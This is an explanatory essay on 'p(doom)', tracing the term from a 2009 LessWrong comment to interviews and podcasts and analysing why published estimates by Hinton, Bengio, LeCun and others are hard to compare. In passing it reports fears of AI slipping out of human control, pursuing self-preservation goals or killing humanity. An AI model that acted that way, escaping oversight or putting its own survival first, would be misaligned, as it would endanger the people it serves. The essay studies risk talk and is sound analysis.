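# P(doom) in public: how AI leaders' stated odds of catastrophe spread, and how they were used

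## What p(doom) means and how the expression left a small forum

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) stands for the probability of an event X, and people usually give their p(doom) as a percentage. The expression began on LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who habitually put numbers on their beliefs. Since 2023 the heads of AI companies, winners of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing) and safety researchers have given such figures in podcasts, interviews and posts. Journalists, campaigners and legislators have repeated them to audiences who had never heard of the forum.

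"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. "Existential catastrophe" is a technical term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting rule by AI systems over surviving humans.

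### A number for a belief

Some probabilities come from counting past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to p(doom), opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count, so its probability can't be calculated this way.

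A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that a thing will happen. In the essay's everyday example, a person looks at a meeting's agenda and at who is coming, and gives a 50% chance that the meeting will waste her time. She is reporting how confident she feels, not working from a table of past meetings. A colleague with the same agenda might say 80% without either of them having made an arithmetical mistake.

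Such numbers must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 5% to extinction by AI this century cannot give 3% to existential catastrophe from AI this century, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe. Beyond that, the theory doesn't dictate which number a speaker should give, and an honest speaker's number may well change. Gary Marcus's essay *p(doom)*, written after he testified about AI in the US Senate in May 2023, quotes Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Grace went through a long calculation in front of an audience, reported that she had put the overall probability at 19% that morning, and advised her listeners not to take it too seriously because she might change it the next day.

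People in the rationalist community mostly know how to interpret a p(doom) figure, but the Cosmos Institute worries that others don't. When an investment strategist tells CNBC that it is 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century, the average viewer takes the figure as an estimate of the real odds, like a weather forecast.

### What a bare figure leaves open

Even a listener who understands that p(doom) reports a belief still has to ask what the belief is about.

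The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines "doom" narrowly, as a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything) killing all humans. Marcus also takes "doom" to mean extinction, and he isn't very worried about it because people live all over the globe and Covid killed only about one in a thousand of them. He would rather discuss p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least one percent of the population (about 80 million people), because he thinks that chance is a good deal higher.

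Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and civilisation can still recover, so an event could meet Marcus's threshold for catastrophe but not theirs. They call a risk existential when humanity can never regain its full potential. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would count as existential under this definition, even if it killed nobody.

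This matters when people compare figures. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, describes two hypothetical people with the same p(doom). One expects machines to strip humans for their atoms. The other expects a slow loss of power in which no one dies and everyone might live very well, but humanity misses out on almost all the value the future could have held. They would probably want different precautions. "Doom" can also cover different sources of harm. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it is a catch-all that includes both bad actors who turn AI into a weapon and systems that slip out of human control. Someone who worries only about systems slipping out of control will give a lower number than someone who counts both.

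P(doom) also leaves the time horizon unspecified. Marcus notes that with no limit the probability is one, since the universe will end eventually, and he takes people to mean something like the next hundred years. The Spectator's version says "in the coming decades". The choice can change the answer a lot. Someone who believes the risk is a steady 0.2% a year would put p(doom) at about 2% over ten years and about 18% over a hundred.

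A conditional estimate gives the probability of one event if another occurs, and mathematicians write it with a vertical bar, read as "given". Marcus distinguishes p(doom | superintelligence), the probability of doom given that superintelligence exists, from plain p(doom). The two differ whenever a person doubts that anyone will build superintelligence. He adds p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption), the chance of a catastrophe given that mediocre AI ends up everywhere, and says this one should trouble even people who regard superintelligence as science fiction.

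An invented case shows how much these gaps matter. A researcher believes that there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century. If someone does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that an existential catastrophe follows within the century. If nobody does, she regards the risk from AI as close to zero. Her overall probability for this century is then

P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20.

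She also thinks that half of that 20% consists of outcomes in which everyone dies, and that half of those deaths would come before 2050. That leaves 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Three interviewers could now get three truthful answers from her:

| What the interviewer asks | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill every human before 2050? | 5% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe this century? | 20% |
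| If someone builds superintelligence this century, will an existential catastrophe follow within the century? | 40% |

Her view is the same in all three interviews. But if the interviewers report only the number she gave for p(doom), some readers will think she is fairly relaxed and others will think she is very frightened. Anyone who reads the three reports in order will think her fear has grown eightfold.

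The reverse can happen too. Suppose a colleague of hers thinks superintelligence is only 25% likely this century but would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. His overall figure is also 20%. They agree on p(doom) but disagree sharply about what would happen if a company built superintelligence, which is presumably what a regulator would most like to know.

A p(doom) figure also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about what people will do about the danger. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) objected that a bare figure sounds like a constant of physics, when the probability might be far lower under effective global AI regulation than if everyone does nothing. Grace had made much the same point on stage, saying that more work on understanding the insides of AI systems would change one of the inputs to her own calculation. A person who says 20% may mean "20%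 if we carry on like this" or "20% after allowing for the efforts I expect us to make", and listeners seldom find out which.

### A sceptic's comment in 2009

The earliest known use of the expression was in a reply to a gloomy post on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and was for many years its best-known voice on the dangers of AI, published the post in May 2009. He wondered whether, among many possible Earths, this one belonged to the group that fails. Tim Tyler, a programmer, replied that humanity's position looked rather good to him and complained about people who predict the end of the world. He argued that such predictions had been made for thousands of years and had always been wrong, and that the Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists uses to show how close they think disaster is, had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over half a century.

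Others in the thread disagreed. One objected that the world's survival so far is not evidence, presumably because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. Another said that, unlike in the time of earlier prophets, there were now plausible ways for the world to end. In a comment dated 25 May, Tyler asked "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, writing that "Doom sells". The astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and people had paid attention.

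Tyler used p(doom) to mean the probability of the end of the world in general, not specifically through AI, and he brought it up to say that the people quoting high values had something to gain. Elsewhere on the forum he compared Yudkowsky's institute to other doom-mongering organisations, which irritated members who found the analogy shallow. Similar suspicions were still around in September 2026, when, according to Axios, some critics took an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction for "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock-market flotation.

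Tyler later said the usage was his when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, looked for its source. He told Roose he had meant the probability of doom, without being too specific about the time scale or what "doom" was. Two of the gaps in the modern figure were therefore there from the start, but they did little harm in a forum argument between people who could ask each other what they meant.

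Few of the people who picked up the expression knew where it came from. Marcus wrote that he couldn't work out its origin. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* opens with its writer admitting he had more or less assumed Yudkowsky coined the concept, until he heard Yudkowsky complain about it. In the thread the post reproduces, Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and that just as they seemed to be listening, "people invented" p(doom) to trade instead.

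P(doom) was a dark in-joke among AI researchers and rationalists. The humour came from using the ordinary notation for a probability to describe the end of the world. Aryeh Englander, a University of Maryland doctoral student whose dissertation was on how to estimate these risks properly, told Marcus that the term was tongue-in-cheek shorthand for more careful concepts that he would treat at length.

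### How the joke got out in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. Marcus noted that some people thought its arrival had raised the odds of doom, though he disagreed. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google and was warning of the dangers of technology he had helped create. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the award with him, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

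The statement showed that the people building these systems took extinction seriously, but it gave no probability, so people were bound to ask for one next. The rationalists already had a term for the answer, p(doom). This is probably a large part of why such odd slang spread so far so quickly, though GPT-4 and Hinton had already made the subject a respectable topic of conversation.

Marcus wrote about p(doom) as the term was spreading beyond a small forum. At a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, he said, the icebreaker was to say your name and give your p(doom). Someone at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, was building a web calculator in which users set their guesses on sliders and got a personal p(doom), which Marcus called "suitable for discussing at Silicon Valley cocktail parties".

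Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, ran one of the first explainers for a general audience in mid-July 2023. Its headline described p(doom) as a dark in-joke that might have become one of the most important questions facing humanity. The article gave Bengio's figure of about 20% and some of the reasoning behind it, so readers could see that it depended partly on a guess about timing. He put a 50% chance on AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance on either the AI or people using it turning the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplied together, those give more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total.

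By December, the press was presenting the joke as a metric. Roose's *New York Times* column of 6 December was headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". He explained the expression as maths-speak for "probability of doom" and said it could refer to AI killing everyone or to other cataclysms that threaten human survival. The next day, Fast Company published Clint Rainey's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), which described a scale from zero to 100 on which people in the technology industry had "scores". Dario Amodei of Anthropic was at 10 to 25 and Yudkowsky was above 95. Rainey acknowledged that nobody knows the actual probability and that the definition of "doom" complicates matters, but the word "scores" still suggests that everyone was answering the same question.

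They had not, and a figure in the same article shows the difficulty. Fast Company cited a survey in which AI engineers gave an average p(doom) of 40. Another survey that year asked AI researchers a much more exact question, about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity within the next hundred years. Their average was 14.4%, and half of them answered 5% or less. The engineers may have been more frightened than the researchers, or they may have been answering a looser question. The two averages alone don't show which.

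## The figures: who said what, and about which event

Between 2023 and late 2026, public statements of p(doom) ranged from below 0.01% to 99.999999%. The thirteen statements below are in date order. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the other entries paraphrase press accounts. Statements from before 2025 are marked "History" because some of the speakers have since said something different. Several of the older wordings come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

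| Speaker | Date and setting | Statement | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023, blog post (history) | 46% that "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" | Permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023, interview with the ABC (history) | "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | "Catastrophic", undefined | None | None |
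| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023, written remark (history) | "my p(doom) > 80%" | Undefined | None | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | March 2024, post on X (history) | "I am at 99.999999%" | Undefined | None | None |
| Elon Musk | March 2024, remarks in Business Insider (history) | Perhaps 20% | AI destroys humanity | None | None |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024, press report (history) | Below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid | AI wipes out humanity | None | None |
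| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024, talk at METR (history) | More than 50% as his own view, 10 to 20% after weighing other people's | The "existential threat" | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025, to Axios | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Undefined | None | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None |
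| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | October 2026, essay in TIME | "about a 50% chance we all die" | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths | None in the essay |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | October 2026, interview | "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" | Humans are gone | 10 years | None |
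| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026, NDTV World Summit | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | None |

Of the eight statements from before 2026, only Christiano's has a time horizon, and it starts when someone builds powerful AI. Four of the five from the autumn of 2026 cover ten years, probably because Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" and interviewers then asked other people about the same period.

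People have also given the same number for quite different events. Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI turns out "catastrophic". Christiano, besides his 46%, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the chance that she would die from AI before 2100, and off the top of her head she said "like 20 percent or something". Krakovna could die in an AI-assisted pandemic that most people survive, so her answer is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction.

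### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton at first refused to give a number. In March 2023, shortly before he left Google, an interviewer asked him for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he laughed, placed it somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and said only that "it's not inconceivable". Later that year he was saying about 10%.

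In June 2024 he took questions at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and gave two figures in one answer. He thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His estimate was something like 10 to 20% when he took account of the opinions of everybody he knew.

Forecasters call the first figure an independent impression, meaning what a person would believe on their own reading of the evidence. The second is an all-things-considered view, which also treats the opinions of other informed people as evidence. The two can be far apart without any inconsistency. Suppose Hinton's own figure was 55%, that he gave it a fifth of the weight, and that the remaining weight went to colleagues whose average was 5%. The result is

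0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15,

in the middle of his range. The weights are invented, but some such averaging must lie behind his answer.

Averaging published figures can count some people's opinions more than once. Hinton's 10 to 20% already takes other people's opinions into account, presumably including LeCun's, so averaging it with LeCun's figure counts LeCun twice. A better way to find out what a group of experts thinks is to collect their independent impressions and average them once.

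Hinton's two numbers have been quoted separately. The *If Anyone Builds It* page quotes "more than 50 percent" and labels it a personal estimate, but leaves out the lower range. Newspapers have mostly quoted the lower range. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (December 2024) gave "10% to 20%" for human extinction within three decades. That was higher than the 10% he gave in 2023, but the same as the range he had given at METR six months earlier. The definite outcome and the thirty-year period were new.

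Hinton's figure of 10% within a decade, from September 2026, originated with Hubinger, who had just posted his own estimate on X. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted Hubinger's post in full. On *Newsnight*, presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he too put the chance of AI wiping everyone out, perhaps in the next ten years, above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he first said this was hard to estimate because humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself. He then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. Derbyshire said "Wow... oh my God" after she repeated the figure and he confirmed it.

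So the interviewer supplied both the number and the period. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* gives the same order of events. Hinton agreed that someone else's figure was reasonable, which is a weaker claim than offering it himself, and he let "greater than 10%" become "10%". He added only a lower limit of his own, as he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

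He also used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. This shift fits with a higher figure for the near future. A constant 10% risk per decade would come to 1 − 0.9³ = 27% over three decades, which is above his December 2024 range of 10 to 20% for that period. Spread evenly, that range would mean only about 3.5 to 7% per decade.

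Hinton's later interviews don't really suggest that he had become more worried. About two weeks after *Newsnight*, he told NDTV that the risk of AI causing catastrophic harm was 10 to 20%. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he called this more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. In October he gave the Guardian the same range, this time for extinction over the coming decades. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report of that interview, says he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He said that if somebody told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get into it.

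Hinton's number has barely moved since mid-2024, but the event it refers to has changed from an unspecified existential threat to extinction in thirty years, then to catastrophic harm, and then to extinction over some decades. This makes sense if he uses 10 to 20% to mean "far too high to ignore". Treating the difference between one year's figure and another's as a trend would be a mistake.

### Yoshua Bengio

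Bengio's 20% is unusual because he explained where some of it came from. He published a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that it would then be turned against humanity, but these multiply to more than 25%.

The simplest way to reconcile these figures is to add a third factor, q, the chance that a large-scale attack on humanity ends in catastrophe, since the attack might fail or people might recover from it. If the second input is at its minimum of 50%, then 0.5 × 0.5 × q = 0.20, so q is 0.8. If the second input was 60%, q is about 0.67. The ABC described the first two inputs as two of several, so he probably did consider a factor like this, or he may have just rounded down.

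The repair also depends on the time horizon. The 50% chance of human-level AI covers only arrival within a decade, and a catastrophe in 2045 would presumably still count. If human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually and the second input stays at 50%, the equation becomes 1 × 0.5 × q = 0.20, so q is 0.4. So even when a figure's inputs are published, readers can't tell whether its author thought humanity would usually lose such a conflict or usually survive it.

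The first input, the chance of human-level AI within a decade, was new. In the same month, Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led many leading researchers, including Hinton, LeCun and himself, to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, which they had previously thought was decades or even centuries away. If he had once put the chance within a decade at 5%, the same reasoning with q = 0.8 would have given 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2%. A change of mind about timing can multiply a person's p(doom) by ten even if their opinion of how dangerous the machines would be does not change.

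His 20% is now more than three years old, and he has since argued differently. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal asked him how real the threat of extinction was. He answered that building machines far smarter than people, with self-preservation goals of their own, was like creating a competitor to humanity (Hindustan Times reprinted the interview as *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*). Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We're Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction* quotes him adding that catastrophic events like extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable".

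An argument from a 1% threshold doesn't depend on a p(doom) of 20%, or on any particular p(doom). It works equally well at 5%, and showing that 20% is ten times too high would not refute it. That may be why Bengio has given the percentage less prominence. When he spoke to the Canadian broadcaster CTV in September 2026, he described harmful side effects "up to the extinction of humanity". Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*, which covered the interview, includes no number. By November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems.

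### Yann LeCun

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was chief AI scientist at Meta when the press reported his estimate of below 0.01% in April 2024. He also called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

Taken literally over a century, LeCun's asteroid comparison puts the danger from AI at least sixty times lower than his figure of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, and one such impact every 66 million years is a chance of roughly 1.5 in a million per century. But LeCun named no period, and perhaps meant the asteroid as a figure of speech.

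Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive can't explain the gap between LeCun's figure and Bengio's, which differ by a factor of at least 2,000. For timing alone to bring Bengio's 20% down to 0.01%, his 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade would have to fall to 0.025%. That would be an extraordinary belief for the head of research at a large AI laboratory, and Bengio had told the Senate that LeCun was among those who had revised their timing estimates. LeCun must therefore reject a later step in the argument, that such systems, or the people using them, would turn on humanity and succeed.

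This is as clear a real disagreement as any in the table. The two men have the same training and won the same prize, and no plausible change in the definition of "doom" would reconcile their numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from September 2026, lists LeCun among the critics who call such percentages gut feelings, a description that would also apply to his own figure.

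### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. That year he wrote that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Few people in this debate have reported so large a change in their estimate.

The change looks even larger in odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means 4 to 1, so his odds of doom rose sixteenfold. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, whatever he saw in those two years would have to be sixteen times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that wasn't. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared during that time and surprised a lot of people, but it is hard to see them as such strong evidence that advanced AI would be deadly.

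A change in his expected timing could explain the move from 20% to 80% more simply. Suppose that in 2021 he thought superintelligence would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, but saw only a 25% chance that anyone would build it in the period he had in mind. Multiplying the two gives 20%. If by 2023 he was practically certain that someone would build it, the result would be about 80%, even if his view of the danger hadn't changed. Timing alone may also explain the change in Bengio's estimate.

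Hendrycks's two sentences fit either account. Someone who hears only that the head of a safety organisation raised his estimate from 20% to 80% will probably assume he learned something alarming about how AI systems behave, but he may have learned only that they were coming sooner.

### Musk, Yampolskiy and Irving

Musk, who has his own AI company, has given figures from about 10% to about 30%. In March 2024, Business Insider reported him as saying that there could be a 20% chance AI destroys humanity, and that people should build it anyway. In September 2026, Axios summed up his position as "as high as 20%", which is too low if he has also said 30%. His highest figure is three times his lowest, but because the figures come without a definition, a time period or any inputs, nobody can tell whether he changed his mind or just picked a different round number.

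Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, wrote on X in March 2024 that he was "at 99.999999%". Three months later Business Insider gave his figure as 99.9%, for AI wiping out humanity within the next hundred years. Although both figures round to 100%, 99.9% leaves humanity one chance in a thousand of surviving, while 99.999999% leaves one in a hundred million. In odds, the gap between his two figures is larger than the gap between 10% and 99.9%.

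No argument about a technology that doesn't yet exist could support eight nines, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far greater than one in a hundred million. Even people who are nearly sure of doom agree. Hinton once attributed a confidence of "99.999" percent to Yudkowsky, and the *If Anyone Builds It* page corrects him, calling five nines "an insane degree of confidence". Yampolskiy's post allowed a thousand times less room for error than that, and is better read as an emphatic "yes".

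Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and has since left for an organisation called Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, though he says he isn't claiming precision. He gives this figure because several of the most basic debates about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

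He had already explained in September how he chose his figure. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language account of his remarks to the British newspaper the Express, he decided some years ago that the risk was somewhere between 10% and 90% and that he couldn't narrow it further. He later concluded that the honest thing was to take the middle of that range.

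A person who is unsure which probability is right should use the average of the candidates. If every value from 10% to 90% seems equally plausible, that average is 50%. But someone who thinks in multiples might regard the step from 10% to 30% as equal to the step from 30% to 90%, since both are a tripling. If plausibility is spread evenly on that scale, the average is about 36%. Irving's 50% therefore depends partly on the scale he used for his uncertainty.

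People who give very different figures may also hold the same opinion. In 2023 an interviewer put his own p(doom) at more than 10% and less than 90%, and Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give the same range. A list would show about 50% for Irving and 10% to 90% for Leike.

In his TIME essay, Irving attributes the deaths to smarter-than-human AI but doesn't write "if anyone builds it", so his 50% reads most plainly as an overall probability. In a mid-October post on X, he reportedly made the figure conditional on someone creating superintelligence. If he put the chance of that at 80%, for example, a conditional 50% would mean 40% overall, while an overall 50% would mean 62.5% once superintelligence exists. He also writes in the essay that human actions will settle the outcome in "two to 10 years", but he doesn't say that everyone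 would be dead by then.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

The same person, with the same beliefs, can give figures that differ by a factor of roughly two to five depending on the question. Christiano puts the chance of most people dying at 20% and the chance of humanity ruining its future at 46%. Hinton's figure is 10 to 20% when he allows for other people's opinions and over 50% when he doesn't.

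In September and October 2026 four people gave odds for the same event, AI killing everyone within about ten years, with no conditions attached. Hubinger gave more than 10%, and Hinton accepted 10%. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported that Turner gave one in three. Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* reported an interview in which Soares gave more than 50% and said he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade.

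These answers still differ by a factor of five, and this time the difference must be mostly disagreement. The comparison is rough. RadarOnline, a tabloid site, gives Turner's figure in its own words. All four men are also worried enough to talk about extinction in public, so the spread among AI researchers is certainly wider.

Among people who take the danger seriously, the choice of question seems able to change a figure by a factor of up to about five, and so does real disagreement. Most figures in the table lie between 10% and 80%, an eightfold range, and either factor could explain much of it. If one speaker says 20% and another says 50%, nobody can tell from the figures alone which speaker is more afraid. IBTimes Australia was wrong to call Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range for a catastrophe to civilisation and Yudkowsky's near-certainty "different numbers on the same claim",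 because Amodei's range includes outcomes that many people would survive.

Some figures also conflict less than they seem to. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that there was a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, and reporters contrasted this with Hinton's 10 to 20%. A person could accept both figures by placing all of the danger after 2030. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) does show that Huang disagrees with Hinton, since he also rejects the idea that any research supports a risk of 10% or more.

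The exact question hardly matters for the most extreme figures in the table. LeCun thinks the danger is negligible, Yampolskiy thinks the chance of survival is negligible, and both would still think so under any definition of doom in common use. In the previous section, changing the outcome, the period and the condition together moved a hypothetical researcher's estimate from 5% to 40%. An effect ten times as large still wouldn't bring LeCun's figure up to Bengio's, let alone Yampolskiy's.

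Even there, the figures alone don't show what people disagree about. Someone may give a low number because they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence, or because they expect people to keep it under control. High numbers are ambiguous too. The *If Anyone Builds It* page points out that one person may be at 80% because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The second person has good reason to campaign for new laws, while the first may see little point. Of the people in the table, Bengio came closest to giving a number that others could argue with, because he named the steps behind it and a critic could say which one was wrong.

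## The interview question: "What's your p(doom)?"

Most published p(doom) figures exist because an interviewer asked for one. Interviewers were asking before they knew the slang, as Hinton's did in March 2023. By December the podcaster Theo Jaffee was already discussing with a guest whether such figures are rigorous. That guest, Liron Shapira, started a show of his own about six months later and made p(doom) its main question. He has since republished the conversation as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*

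Podcast hosts now ask the question even of guests who have never worked on AI. The hosts of *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* technology podcast, asked Lina Khan, then the chief US competition regulator. Musk gave his odds of catastrophe on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast.

People also ask the question at conferences. At LessOnline 2025, a gathering popular with the rationalist community, Liron Shapira put it to Carl Feynman, an AI engineer who has known Yudkowsky since the 1990s. Feynman said he had lowered his figure when a number of prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence. At the same conference a year later, Shapira ran a session that he published as *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* He defended each of his claims for fifteen minutes against anyone who queued up. If half the audience raised their flags, his producer brought on the next challenger.

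### Lex Fridman and Sundar Pichai, June 2025

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a podcast of very long interviews, put the question to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It comes about 45 minutes into the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. Fridman began by making the question easy to dismiss, calling it a "kitchen question" about a "ridiculous concept".

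Then he defined it, saying that philosophically minded people in AI think about the probability that AGI and then ASI "might destroy all of human civilization". AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people in every area, and ASI is superintelligence. Many interviewers define the term less fully, but his definition still leaves unclear whether civilisation counts as destroyed if a few million people survive as farmers. Fridman set no time limit beyond calling the threat "long-term", and he didn't say whether to assume that somebody builds ASI.

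Fridman gave his own figure, about 10%, then asked Pichai whether he ever thought about this threat and what his p(doom) would be.

Pichai answered only the easier question. "For sure", he said, adding that he had always felt people must think actively about the risks of AI. He then mentioned p(doom) by name, but only to say that it comes up now and then in Google's micro kitchens, the snack areas where staff chat. He said a leader who aligns an organisation's incentives can achieve almost anything, but organising all of humanity that way is very hard. If p(doom) really were high, though, he thought everyone would at some point unite to bring it down, giving the risk a "self-modulating aspect". He said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but called himself optimistic and said he had a lot of faith in humanity.

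He never gave a number, but he distinguished the danger if nobody reacts from the danger that remains after people do. His answer is consistent with a p(doom) of either 10% or 40%. If he put the underlying risk at 50% and expected humanity to head off four-fifths of it, his p(doom) would be 10%, the same as Fridman's. If he expected humanity to head off only one-fifth, it would be 40%.

Pichai's optimism depends on people seeing the danger in time. A later guest on Shapira's show pointed out that people usually have plenty of time to act once they recognise a problem, but with AGI they might not. Pichai also talked about what humanity would do without saying what Google would do, which he has more control over.

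Fridman didn't ask again. He praised the answer and moved on to the probability of doom *without* AI, since people have other ways to destroy themselves and AI might help prevent some of them. Pichai agreed. Anyone deciding whether to build AI should compare the total risk with it and the total risk without it. A 10% danger from AI would be a weaker reason not to build it if AI also removed a similar danger from war and disease.

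The highlight that opens Fridman's episode cuts from Pichai's childhood memories to his remarks on p(doom), leaving out Fridman's question, his definition and his own figure of 10%. The two transcripts of Pichai's remarks also differ. In the transcript of the full conversation, Pichai says he thinks the underlying risk is pretty high. In the highlight's transcript, he says his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which is nearly the opposite. According to Fridman's site, its human transcribers may have made errors. The full version is probably closer to what Pichai meant, because he goes on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", which only makes sense if he has just conceded that the risk is high.

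A ten-minute excerpt, Lex Clips' *Google CEO* (2025), appeared the day after the episode. getAbstract's *Google CEO* (2025), a short digest of that clip, lists "existential risk probabilities" among the topics the two men explore, although the only probability in the exchange was Fridman's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, quoted Pichai on the high underlying risk and on his faith in humanity, but left out his statement that he was optimistic.

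### Doom Debates

Shapira thinks there is a 50% chance of doom. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, he describes his show, Doom Debates, as one big debate on "the P(Doom) question". The show had 167 episodes by early June 2026, according to a directory listing. The question has its own segment, "What's Your P(Doom)?", which Shapira writes with a trademark sign. In the episode *Doomsday Clock Physicist Warns AI Is Major Threat to Humanity!* (2026), the guest, Daniel Holz, reached the question in under five minutes. Holz helps set the Doomsday Clock, which Tim Tyler was complaining about when he coined the expression "p(doom)". A livestream in May 2026 featured a seven-year-old's p(doom).

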